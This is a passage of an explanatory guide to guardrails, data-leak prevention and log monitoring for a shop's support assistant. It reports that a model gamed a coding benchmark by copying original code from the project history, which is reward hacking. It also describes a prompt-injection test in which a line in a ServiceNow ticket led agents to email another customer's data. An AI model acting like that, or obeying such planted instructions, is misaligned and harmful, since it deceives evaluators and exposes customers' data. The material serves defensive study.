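This kind of cascade benefits slightly when the same insults are hard for both checks to detect. The 19 insults that the first check catches are probably the obvious ones, so the second check may confirm nearly all of them. But neither check is likely to catch the subtle ones. In the Gemini study, the selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of single-message attacks. When a model disguised such attacks in a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

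Two checks may share fewer false alarms if they are different kinds of detector, since a probe and a judge use different evidence. The staff can measure the overlap by running the second check on a few hundred harmless replies that the first one flagged. The second check's error rate on ordinary replies doesn't measure this overlap.

### When is it worth blocking a reply?

A detector gives a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the shop blocks the reply. Let P be the chance that the reply is an insult. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless reply, and C_miss the cost of sending an insult. Blocking has an expected cost of

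(1 − P) × C_block

because it does harm only if the reply was fine. Sending has an expected cost of

P × C_miss

The shop should block when sending costs more:

P × C_miss > (1 − P) × C_block

Solving for P gives

P > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Blocking a good reply costs the shop about as much as an incomplete answer, or $0.50. Suppose the shop puts the cost of an insult at $500, which is between the $200 for an ordinary insult and the average of about $1,200 that allows for an occasional newspaper story. The shop should then block any reply whose chance of being an insult is above 0.50/500.50, or about 1 in 1,000.

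This threshold makes the second check look much less useful than its 64% precision suggests:

| Set-up | Insults sent per month | Good replies blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 | $10,000 |
| First check only | 1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both checks, independent errors | 1.95 | 10 | $980 |
| Both checks, second wrongly confirms 14% | 1.95 | 141 | $1,045 |

A reply that the first check flags has a 1.9% chance of being an insult, which is 19 times the threshold, so the shop should block it without running the judge. A second check saves at most $20, before subtracting its own cost, because it lets about one more insult through. If a blocked reply cost $5, perhaps because the customer gives up and phones, and the two checks' errors were independent, the second check would reduce the total cost from $5,500 to $1,025.

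The rule also supports transferring customers to an employee when they threaten legal action. Before the model writes its next reply to such a customer, there is a 10% chance that the reply will be an insult. The 200 transfers prevent insults that would cost $10,000 in total, so they are worthwhile if each transfer costs less than $50.

P has to be a real probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Suppose the staff train a classifier on a set in which half of the replies are insults, and it gives a new reply a score of 0.9. In the training set, that score might mean odds of 9 to 1 that the reply is an insult. In live traffic, where only 1 reply in 50,000 is an insult, the odds are 50,000 times lower. The probability is then about 0.018%, well below the threshold. The score would have to reach about 0.98 to justify blocking the reply, but a score of 0.01 would be enough if the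 customer had mentioned a lawyer late in a long conversation.

When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. Because attacks are very rare, this doesn't imply that they considered one false positive worse than one missed attack. The shop should also give the false positive rate more weight, even though an insult costs it 1,000 times as much as a blocked reply. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point would block 10,000 good replies and cost $5,000, while lowering recall by one percentage point would let through 0.2 insults and cost $100. By this calculation, the shop should give the false positive rate 50 times the weight of the miss rate.

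### How many good replies do guardrails block?

With 95% recall, the shop's guardrail prevents insults that would cost $9,500 a month. It stops being worthwhile when it blocks 19,000 good replies a month, a false positive rate of 1.9%.

The detectors in the Gemini study wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of ordinary coding requests, some of which came from real use of Google's products, with personal details removed. If the rates were the same for the shop's replies, the best detector would block 1,000 good replies a month and the worst would cost about as much as it saved. Good replies that resemble offensive ones would raise these figures, so a shop that gets many complaints about rude couriers should expect more blocked replies.

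Some security filters interfere much more. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş collected published results for systems that protect models from malicious tools. One system rejected between 2.4% and 29.4% of harmless servers, depending on which model it used. Another, with all its protections on, wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless cases and reduced the share of tasks that the application completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. The drop in completed tasks shows how the false positives affected users.

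The shop can measure over-blocking fairly easily by saving every reply the software blocks and having staff read a sample. Missed insults are much harder to count because they are hidden among a million other replies.

### The same filter, 11.70% or 1.51%

A filter can also refer a doubtful text to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Published error rates then depend on whether a referral counts as a flag. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own prompt-injection filter on 1,521 harmless and 3,479 malicious texts. Its false positive rate was 11.70% and its recall 94.77% when referrals counted as flags, but 1.51% and 0.80% when only blocks counted.

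Both pairs of figures are correct, but the full results are more useful than either:

| Texts | Allowed | Referred to a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 88.3% | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Malicious | 5.2% | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The filter referred 68.5% of all the texts to a person. It blocked very few, and it was more likely to block a harmless text than a malicious one. The shop should expect a lower referral rate, about 10%, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless. That is 100,000 replies a month, which would take about 1,700 hours to read at a minute each, while customers wait.

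A judge added to the filter read about a third of the texts and turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them on malicious texts and 49 on harmless ones. This did not change the filter's headline figures, which count referrals as flags. If only blocks count as flags, the judge raised recall from 0.80% to 42.28% and the false positive rate from 1.51% to 4.73%.

The audit also found that the test texts had made the filter look better than it was. About two thirds of them were inside one of five standard wrappers that imitated a tool call, and real messages don't come in these wrappers. Wrapping harmless texts reduced the false positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%, and wrapping malicious ones raised the detection rate from 86% to 98%.

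All 23 harmless texts that the filter blocked without the judge had triggered a keyword check. The check was meant for the application's replies, but the software ran it on the first 100 characters of the input. One blocked text was about how to reset a forgotten password, a common question for a support assistant.

The other 28 texts that the filter blocked were malicious. Its main scoring rule blocked 24 of them, all within the first 48 texts of the run. The filter then finished a warm-up period and its thresholds changed. It later referred some of the same texts that it had blocked at the start. If the shop had tested the filter on 40 examples right after switching it on, it would have measured thresholds that almost none of its customers would encounter.

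## How do applications leak data, and what catches each kind of leak?

Unlike an insult, a leak depends on who reads the reply. "Your parcel will go to 14 Mill Lane" is a good answer for the customer who lives there and a leak for anyone else. Even an accurate detector can't distinguish the two cases if it reads only the reply, because the words are the same.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a formal definition for leaks from retrieved documents. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with retrieved documents.) If S is the sensitive part of the documents and y the reply, a verbatim leak occurs when

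s ⊆ y for some s in S

which means that the reply contains a sensitive passage word for word. For the shop, S has to change with the reader, because a customer's address is sensitive for everyone except that customer. A paraphrase would escape the definition, though it could do as much harm.

A leak check therefore has to account for who is reading the reply and whose data it contains. Even that check would miss some leaks in which the data never appears in a reply.

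### Personal data in the training text

A model can repeat passages from its training text. Singapore Law Watch reports that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission warned in July 2026 that generative models could expose children's data or health and credit records, and that such data can be hard to remove after training. The commission's guidelines introduce a special notice for people whose data goes into these models.

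Permission checks can't protect data that a model has memorized, because the model has no record of which facts belong to whom. Developers can train it to refuse requests for the data, but the data may still be in the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, points out that refusal rates measure whether a system follows a policy rather than whether the information has been erased.

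The right control is to keep personal data out of the training text. The supplier trained its model before most of the shop's customers wrote to the assistant, so the model could learn their addresses only from later training on the shop's conversations. The shop can forbid this training in its contract, or remove personal details before sharing any conversations with the supplier.

### Documents retrieved for the wrong reader

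In January 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot Chat, an assistant in its office programs, was summarizing emails that users had labelled confidential. Companies had set rules to block the assistant from reading such emails, but according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, it could still read the Sent and Draft folders. My Big Plunge's *Microsoft Copilot Chat Error Exposes Confidential Emails to AI Tool* reports Microsoft's position that people saw only what they were already authorized to see. If so, the assistant read emails it should have been blocked from reading but did not reveal them to anyone unauthorized.

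The same kind of fault would be worse with a shared collection of documents. *RAG Security and Privacy* gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details from a patient's file. Retrieval software usually looks for passages that resemble the question, and a patient's file may resemble it more closely than any leaflet does.

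The remedy is a permission check before retrieval. In the shop it would work like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the server stores the customer's number with the session.
2. The customer asks about an order, and the model calls the order lookup.
3. The server adds the customer's number from the session to the database query. The model can't change it.
4. The database returns only records with that number.
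5. The server adds those records to the model's text.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the lookup uses only an order number that the model copied from the conversation, a customer who mistypes a digit will see a stranger's order.

Some developers instead retrieve everything relevant and tell the model not to reveal secrets. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) tested six known attacks on retrieval systems with 14 models and four datasets. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, presumably because they also followed the attackers' instructions. Making answers more faithful to the retrieved documents could also increase leakage. So the shop can't rely on a better model to prevent leaks, and an upgrade might make them worse.

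Zhang and colleagues also found that total leakage was close to the product of two separate effects, one from the attacker's choice of queries and the other from the instructions that make the model repeat the retrieved records. In a hypothetical case where the queries retrieve 40% of the records and the model repeats half of those, the attacker gets 20%. A permission check stops the queries from retrieving other people's records, so the attacker gets none of them, however closely the model follows the instructions.

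*Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which row-level security, a database feature that applies a permission rule to every row, cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The count alone is weak evidence, because a system that still leaked at 0.2% would have a 13.5% chance of showing no leaks in that test. The method's design is a better reason to trust it, because the database never returns the forbidden rows.

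That holds only if someone has switched the feature on and set it up correctly. In a case that involved no AI, PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Stepup (Sup) Pte Ltd* describes a company that misconfigured its row-level security, so anyone with a public key could view every table. Somebody took the data of about 607 people and posted it on the company's Discord channel in June 2025.

Filters based on meaning are less dependable than fixed rules. The survey mentions a confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74.35% when users left the project's name out of their questions. Wrong labels can also cause leaks, and one retrieval defence remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong. If the shop files a returns form under the wrong customer, even a perfect permission check will let that customer see it.

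An answer can also leak data when it is passed on to someone with fewer permissions than the user. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) discusses an assistant that helps draft email replies. The user may be allowed to read the salary list when the recipient is not, so the software has to check the permissions of everyone in the exchange. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that a model can infer something sensitive by combining documents that are harmless on their own. This matters a lot in a company's internal search tool, but less in the shop, where each customer can reach only public help pages and their own orders.

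### Sessions and caches that get mixed up

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to a cache, a fast temporary store used so the servers don't have to query the main database for every request.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for responses. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection and went to the next request, which came from an unrelated user. Usually the data was the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the software accepted another user's data as valid. The bug was in a free software library and became serious when OpenAI made a change at 1 a.m. Pacific time that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

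The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a card. OpenAI believes strangers saw the data of far fewer subscribers, because someone had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page to see it.

The language model played no part in this leak. A permission check before the lookup would also have passed, because the server requested the right user's data and received someone else's. The application has to check the data after it comes back. OpenAI added a check that the data returned by the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The shop's software could likewise compare the customer number in each returned record with the one in the session and show an error if they differ. An error harms the shop about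 as much as an incomplete answer does.

The shop can also leak data through saved replies. If it saves the answer to "Where is my parcel?" and reuses it to save money, the next customer who types the same words will get the first customer's delivery details. The software should save only answers that come entirely from public help pages, or file each saved answer under the customer's number.

Applications have to keep customers' data separate in every service that their sessions share. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the security company Check Point Research found a gap in this separation in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran each account's programs in a separate environment, but all the environments could read and write notes in the same internal service. In a demonstration, the researchers used that service to pass one account's email data to another.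 OpenAI has since closed that path.

### Hidden instructions and outgoing requests

The Check Point demonstration also relied on prompt injection, and a support ticket can carry the same kind of hidden instructions. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test that Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni ran on ServiceNow, a platform where several agents can work together on customers' requests. He added a line to a ticket asking any agent that read it to email him data from another person's ticket. One agent passed the task to others that could read customer records and send email, and they carried it out.

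ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks the only real fix is to have a person approve such actions, which he admits would defeat much of the purpose.

The shop's assistant has a narrower job, so the shop can restrict it more. While the assistant handles a customer's message, its tools should have only that customer's permissions, so it has no one else's data to send. Its email tool should write only to the address on the customer's account, and its server should be able to contact only approved destinations.

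These limits are easy to leave incomplete. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reports that Check Point's researchers found an outgoing path that ChatGPT's safeguards did not cover, through which data could leave without the user noticing. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026. The shop's staff should test their own limits from the inside by trying to send a harmless sentence to an unapproved destination over every kind of connection the server has.

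### Shared chats in search results

Anthropic lets Claude users share a conversation through a link that anyone can open without logging in. In July 2026, Reddit users noticed that search engines were listing these pages. In *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*, Jacobs counts at least 200 conversations, some with names, contact details and work histories. Others had documents with primary school children's names and phone numbers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*.

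A website can use a robots.txt file to ask search engines not to open certain pages, and a "noindex" label to tell them not to list a page. If a page has both, a search engine that obeys robots.txt never opens the page and so never reads the label. It can still list the page's address if it finds a link to it elsewhere. Claude's shared pages had both when Search Engine Journal checked on 27 July. Business Standard, citing WIRED, reports that the pages had no noindex label. Both accounts could be right, since Search Engine Journal could not tell when Anthropic had added the label.

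Horne (2026) reports in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that Anthropic said it had given search engines no directory of chats, so people had probably posted the links in public. Google answered that site owners control what search engines list. Jacobs points out that Claude told users that "anyone with the link" could view a chat but didn't clearly warn them about search engines. ChatGPT and Grok had already had the same problem, so it was foreseeable.

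Ravindra Baviskar of the security company Sophos told Business Standard that platforms should keep shared chats out of search results unless users opt in, and should make links easy to revoke. Requiring a login to view chats is simpler for the shop, and customers can still show a conversation to a partner on their own phone.

### Chat logs in open storage

302.ai gives its customers access to many companies' models. On 2 August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that one of 302.ai's cloud storage areas was open to the public. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some of which contained birth dates and home addresses. The researchers told the company on 11 August and saw on 8 September that the storage was closed. They have no evidence that anyone else downloaded the files.

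The logs included conversations between a manufacturer's support chatbot and customers who had probably never heard of 302.ai. A supplier could leak the shop's customer conversations in the same way, even if the shop's own assistant made no mistakes.

Staff can look for open storage by trying to read the shop's files from outside without a password, and by asking suppliers to do the same. They can also limit the damage by deleting old logs, though this leaves fewer past conversations to replay. One month of logs is still enough for nearly all the tests described earlier, and would expose about a twenty-fourth as much as two years of logs if the storage were left open.

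### A mass email from Bee Cheng Hiang

Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses on 25 April 2026. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission found that an employee had asked an AI tool to write a program to send a mass email in batches, but hadn't asked it to hide the recipients from each other (Chee, 2026, *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*). The program differed from a correct one by only a couple of brackets, but it sent each email to 1,000 customers at once, so every recipient could see up to 999 other addresses.

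The regulator called this human error, not a malfunction of the AI tool. The employee had tested the program by checking its activity log, but had not opened a test email to see what customers would receive. Nobody else reviewed the work, and the company had no policy on using such tools. The company has since promised an independent review of AI-written code that handles personal data, test emails to dummy accounts, and an automatic block on mass emails with several addresses in one field.

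It was the first AI-related breach anyone had reported to the PDPC, yet no customer had been talking to an AI. Several of the other cases are similar:

| Case | Where the data appeared | Could a check of replies have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Summaries of labelled emails | Only if it knew the labels |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Chat titles, account pages, emails | No |
| ServiceNow test | An email that an agent sent | Only if it also covered tools |
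| Claude's shared chats | Search results | No |
| 302.ai | Public cloud storage | No |
| Bee Cheng Hiang | The address field of marketing emails | No |

None of the four cases marked "No" was a model failure. However, the shop's own two leaks a month do appear in replies, because the faulty lookup gives the model the wrong record, so a detector has a chance of catching them.

### Patterns and checksums

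Software can recognise some personal data by its form. An email address has an @ sign, and a payment card number usually has 16 digits and passes a checksum. To calculate the checksum, the software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is divisible by 10.

The checksum is meant to catch typing mistakes, and it is a weak test of whether a number is a card number. For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit makes the total divisible by 10, so one in 10 random 16-digit numbers passes. If the shop's order numbers have 16 random digits and 300,000 replies a month include one, the detector will wrongly flag about 30,000 of those replies. The shop can avoid this by issuing only order numbers that fail the checksum.

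Full card numbers and passwords are exceptions to the rule that a detector can't identify a leak from the reply alone. The assistant should never write them to anybody, including their owner, so the shop can block every match.

### How much do personal-data detectors find?

Names and addresses have no fixed form, so detectors for them rely on lists, context or a trained model. Published results vary widely. *PIIBench* (2026) tested Presidio, a free, mainly rule-based tool from Microsoft, on text from several public datasets. (PII means personally identifiable information.) *REDACT* (2026) compared Presidio with large language models on data in several languages and reported results for the most sensitive details separately. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) tested its own small model and several others on legal and medical text.

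| Test | Detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| *PIIBench* | Presidio | 12.7% |
| *REDACT*, most sensitive details | Presidio | 7% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |
| *GLiNER2-PII*, legal and medical text | GLiNER2-PII | 68% to 72% |
| | Other GLiNER models | 31% to 43% |
| | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 64% to 67% |

The tests use different texts and scoring rules, so only figures within one test are comparable. *PIIBench*, for example, counts a hit only if the detector marks exactly the right words and gives them the right type, which is stricter than the shop needs. Still, Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench*, although it has a rule for them. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a different set of detection rules had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 95.5% on bank cards and 100% on email addresses. A shop that relies on a rule should therefore test it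 on its own replies.

Incomplete or disguised details are harder to detect. In *REDACT*, Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of obfuscated ones, and its overall score did not reflect how badly it did on the most sensitive data. Higher recall can also come with many false alarms. About three quarters of what OpenAI's Privacy Filter marked in the legal and medical texts was wrong according to that test's labels.

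*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors' recall more fairly by first setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of 100,000 real WildChat conversations.

Even a perfect detector of personal data would be nearly useless to the shop on its own. Suppose that 200,000 of the million monthly replies properly mention the customer's own name or address. The detector would flag all of them along with the two leaks, for a precision of 0.001%. The software also has to compare each name or address the detector finds with the logged-in customer's records. If the records don't contain it, the reply may be a leak.

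The comparison needs some exceptions, such as the shop's own address and any address the customer has just typed. The second exception can miss a leak, because a customer could type a guess at where somebody lives and a reply confirming the guess would pass.

With a recall of 70%, the detector would catch an average of 1.4 of the two leaks a month if each leak contained a single detail. A leaked record usually contains several. If it has a name, a street address and an email address, and the detector's mistakes are independent, the detector will find at least one of them 97% of the time. The mistakes probably aren't quite independent, since a foreign name and a foreign address may both confuse the detector. Because a leak costs the shop $20,000, the blocking rule from the previous section justifies withholding a reply even if the chance that it contains a leak is only 1 in 40,000.

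### Decoy records

A decoy record is a false customer record that staff plant in the database, with a name, address and email address that exist nowhere else. If any of these appears where it shouldn't, data has leaked. An exact text search is enough to find them, gives almost no false alarms, and doesn't require staff to read any real customer's data.

However, decoys rarely catch the shop's kind of leak in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 customer records are decoys, a leak of one random record has a 0.1% chance of exposing a decoy. At two leaks a month, the first alarm would take about 42 years on average. A 95% chance of at least one alarm would require 1.5 billion replies, or 125 years of traffic.

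Decoys are much more useful in directed tests. The staff can set up a copy of the application in which every customer is a decoy, so that any mix-up exposes a decoy's record. They can then run many sessions at once and reproduce conditions that might cause a mix-up. For example, they can cancel large numbers of requests halfway, as in the ChatGPT fault. If this raises the leak rate from 1 in 500,000 requests to 1 in 1,000, the staff will have a 95% chance of seeing a leak within 3,000 requests.

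A copy of the service may lack a fault that the live one has, as Anthropic's routing bug showed, so staff can also log in to the live assistant as decoy customers and ask about their invented orders. Staff know everything these accounts should contain, so any other customer's details in a reply prove a leak. This works even though only 0.1% of records are decoys, because the leaked details can belong to any customer. However, a leak would show the tester a real person's data, so the test itself could cause a breach.

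A few decoys in the live database are enough to catch large leaks. If somebody copies 3,000 of the 100,000 records at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is a decoy. The staff could also put different decoys in each supplier's list, so that mail from a stranger to a decoy address would suggest which supplier had lost the data. One decoy address on Bee Cheng Hiang's list could also have helped, if an employee had checked its inbox before the remaining batches went out.

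### Reporting a leak to the authorities

If the shop has customers in the European Union, it may also be legally required to report a leak. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify its national data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A company does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk.

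The GDPR sets no minimum number of victims for a breach to be reportable. A company would have to report a single reply that gave a woman's new address to a violent former partner, because it puts her at serious risk. It might not have to report the loss of 10,000 properly encrypted records if nobody else has the key. Accidental disclosure also counts as a breach, so a faulty order lookup can cause one without any attacker. If the risk to a person is high, Article 34 generally requires the company to tell that person as well.

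The notification must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected (where possible), the likely consequences, and what the company is doing about it. The company must explain any late report and keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. A supplier that handles data for the shop must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. That duty would matter in a case like 302.ai's, where the storage stayed open for weeks after the researchers' warning.

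Singapore's regulator, the PDPC, learned of Bee Cheng Hiang's breach two days after the emails went out. It accepted the company's promise to improve, although the law allows fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

The shop has to decide whether to report each leak it discovers, and at the current rate there could be 24 a year. If a customer writes on Friday afternoon that the assistant has shown her a stranger's address, the staff have until Monday afternoon to judge the risk to the stranger and check the logs for anyone else exposed by the same fault. If they can't finish in time, Article 33 lets them report the leak they know about and supply further information in stages.

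## How are rare failures found in the records of live use?

When a customer reports seeing a stranger's address, the staff know which conversation to open. Most failures go unreported, so the staff have to find them among the month's million logged replies. Reading a random 1% of these, or 10,000 replies, would take 167 hours at a minute each. That sample would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one of the month's 20 insults (1 − 0.99²⁰) and a 2% chance of containing either of the two leaks.

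### Samples, flags, complaints and tickets

Suppose that one insulted customer in ten complains. The shop's sources of evidence then compare roughly like this:

| Source | Insults found per month | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1% sample | 0.2 on average | Nearly everything rare |
| Detector flags | 19, among about 1,000 harmless replies | Failures that nobody told it to look for |
| Complaints | 2 | Customers who leave without a word |
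| Support tickets | Perhaps 1 or 2 more | Whatever the employee left out of the ticket |
| Outside reports | Almost none | Failures that stay private |

Only the random sample gives a rate without further assumptions. Complaints could double because insults doubled, or because the shop made its feedback button bigger. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Across Pinterest's policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some users don't report such content because they went looking for it, much as the shop's customers don't report overly generous refunds.

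The staff should search the text of tickets as well as their categories. An insulted customer may phone about her parcel and mention the insult in passing, and the employee will file the call under late deliveries. Outside reports are few, but they cover places that the reply logs don't. Outsiders found both the Claude chats in search results and 302.ai's open storage.

Complaints also provide a check on the detector. If customers complain about ten real insults over five months and the detector had flagged nine of them, the exact interval for its recall is 56% to 99.7%. This estimate is rough and probably too high, since customers are more likely to complain about the most obvious insults.

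### Sampling by suspicion score

Most detectors compute a score for each reply before flagging any, and the staff can use the scores to decide which replies to read. Suppose they read the 5,000 highest-scoring replies and find 15 insults. They then read 5,000 chosen at random from the other 995,000 and find none.

The staff know of 15 insults, but that is not an estimate of the total. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/5,000 × 995,000, or about 600, for the number of insults in the unread replies, which actually contain five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those five, the staff would have to read about 450,000 more replies.

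To turn such a sample into a total, they weight each confirmed failure by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ

where πᵢ is the probability that the sampling plan would pick reply i. Each high-scoring reply was certain to be read, so it counts once. A reply from the remainder had a 1 in 199 chance, so an insult found there counts as 199. The estimate will be 15 in about 97.5% of months and 214 in nearly all the others. It averages out to the true 20, but no single month's estimate will be close to it.

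Pinterest avoids a sharp boundary between the two groups by giving every item its own weight,

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views and s a risk score from an existing model. The exponents ν and γ set how much each of these matters, and the small constant ε keeps even the lowest-scoring items eligible. Sampling in proportion to w raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples to between 6 and 11 times what sampling by views alone had produced.

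Relying too heavily on the score can make estimates less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, Dobi and colleagues found that raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few items then had most of the weight. The shop's insults are 250 times rarer than the simulated violations, so its estimates would be much less stable.

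The weights also protect against a score that gets worse over time. When Dobi and colleagues degraded their score, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth and only the interval widened, by up to 63%. A shop that read only its high-scoring replies would find fewer insults after such a change and might wrongly conclude that insults had become rarer.

### Reading a hundred conversations by hand

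A suspicion score depends on someone's judgment of what is suspicious. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, argue that a team should read real conversations before choosing metrics. Otherwise it tends to adopt the generic metrics in its software, which may have little to do with how its application fails.

In Husain and Shankar's method, someone who knows the business reads complete conversations and writes open-ended notes on whatever seems wrong. Noting the first error in each conversation helps, because it may cause later ones. The reader then sorts the notes into kinds of failure and counts them. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise reading at least 30 conversations before letting a model suggest anything, since its early guesses can bias the reader. They recommend reading at least 100 in total, and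 continuing while new kinds of failure still appear.

This works well for the shop's common problem. A hundred random conversations contain about 500 replies, of which ten are incomplete answers, but there is only a 1% chance that any reply contains an insult. A kind of failure that affects 3% of all conversations has about a 5% chance of not appearing among 100, so the staff may wrongly conclude that their list is finished when the last few dozen conversations reveal nothing new. Choosing varied conversations instead of random ones makes such failures more likely to appear, but the counts then no longer show how common each kind is.

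Rarity also makes it harder for the staff to build a judge. Husain and Shankar suggest 30 to 50 examples of the failure for refining a judge and another 30 to 50 for the final test. Even if the shop found every insult, collecting that many would take three to five months, and for leaks it would take 30 to 50 months. Targeted tests can supply the missing examples. The second round of insult tests alone produced 59, but they all came from one kind of conversation.

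### Grouping conversations by model

Nobody can read 200,000 conversations a month, but a model can summarise them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the Anthropic system that much later work builds on. It proceeds as follows:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
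3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Grouping conversations can reveal problems that none of them shows alone. Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam. The company also had a model grade how concerning conversations were, then compared each group's average grade with how often the company's safety classifiers flagged that group. This showed that the classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications and the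 combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It would spread the shop's 20 insults across groups about late parcels, faulty goods and refunds, where they would go unnoticed.

Later work partly avoids this problem by classifying conversations before grouping them. Sharma and colleagues used a cheap model to discard irrelevant conversations, had a stronger model grade the rest, and grouped only those with signs of harm. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. Among 1.5 million conversations, 0.048% showed signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the grading model wrongly flagged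 1 in 10,000 conversations, about a fifth of the cases would be false. The researchers also had to know beforehand what harm they were screening for.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares agents' actions across models or tasks to find problems that no one has specified in advance. The tool summarises each action, places similar actions near each other on a map, and highlights areas where one model or task has more actions than the others. On Commit0, a programming test, it highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked up the original code in the project's history and copied it. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

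In three such tests, reviewers would have to check 6 to 23 times as many actions to reach a confirmed problem with random sampling as with the tool's ranking. A model judge might not have helped, because when Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar lookup, it called the lookup routine until they gave it a report of the problem.

The shop could use this method to compare the assistant's old and new versions, or its replies in two languages. But the cheating in one of the tests made up 2% of a model's actions, which is 1,000 times as common as the shop's insults. The comparison would also miss a fault that is equally common in both versions.

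### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three rare kinds of conversation occur in live traffic. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of each, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used a detection system to find matching conversations.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
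|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages, as they were with Anthropic's routing bug.

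OpenAI called the figures initial and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. It accepted some false positives to catch more real cases, but published no margins of error or error rates for the detection system. If the system wrongly marked 1 message in 20,000, half of the messages counted in the 0.01% would be false positives.

These figures describe ChatGPT's users, not its failures. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in live traffic, but it did not say how common such replies had been. On a deliberately hard test of more than 1,000 conversations, the share of unsatisfactory replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. This difference is a good reason not to treat improvement on hard tests as improvement in live use.

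Clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect detector. In a later post about recognising context, OpenAI said that signs of risk can be spread over several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. A detector that reads one message at a time will miss some of these signs.

### Privacy, retention and access

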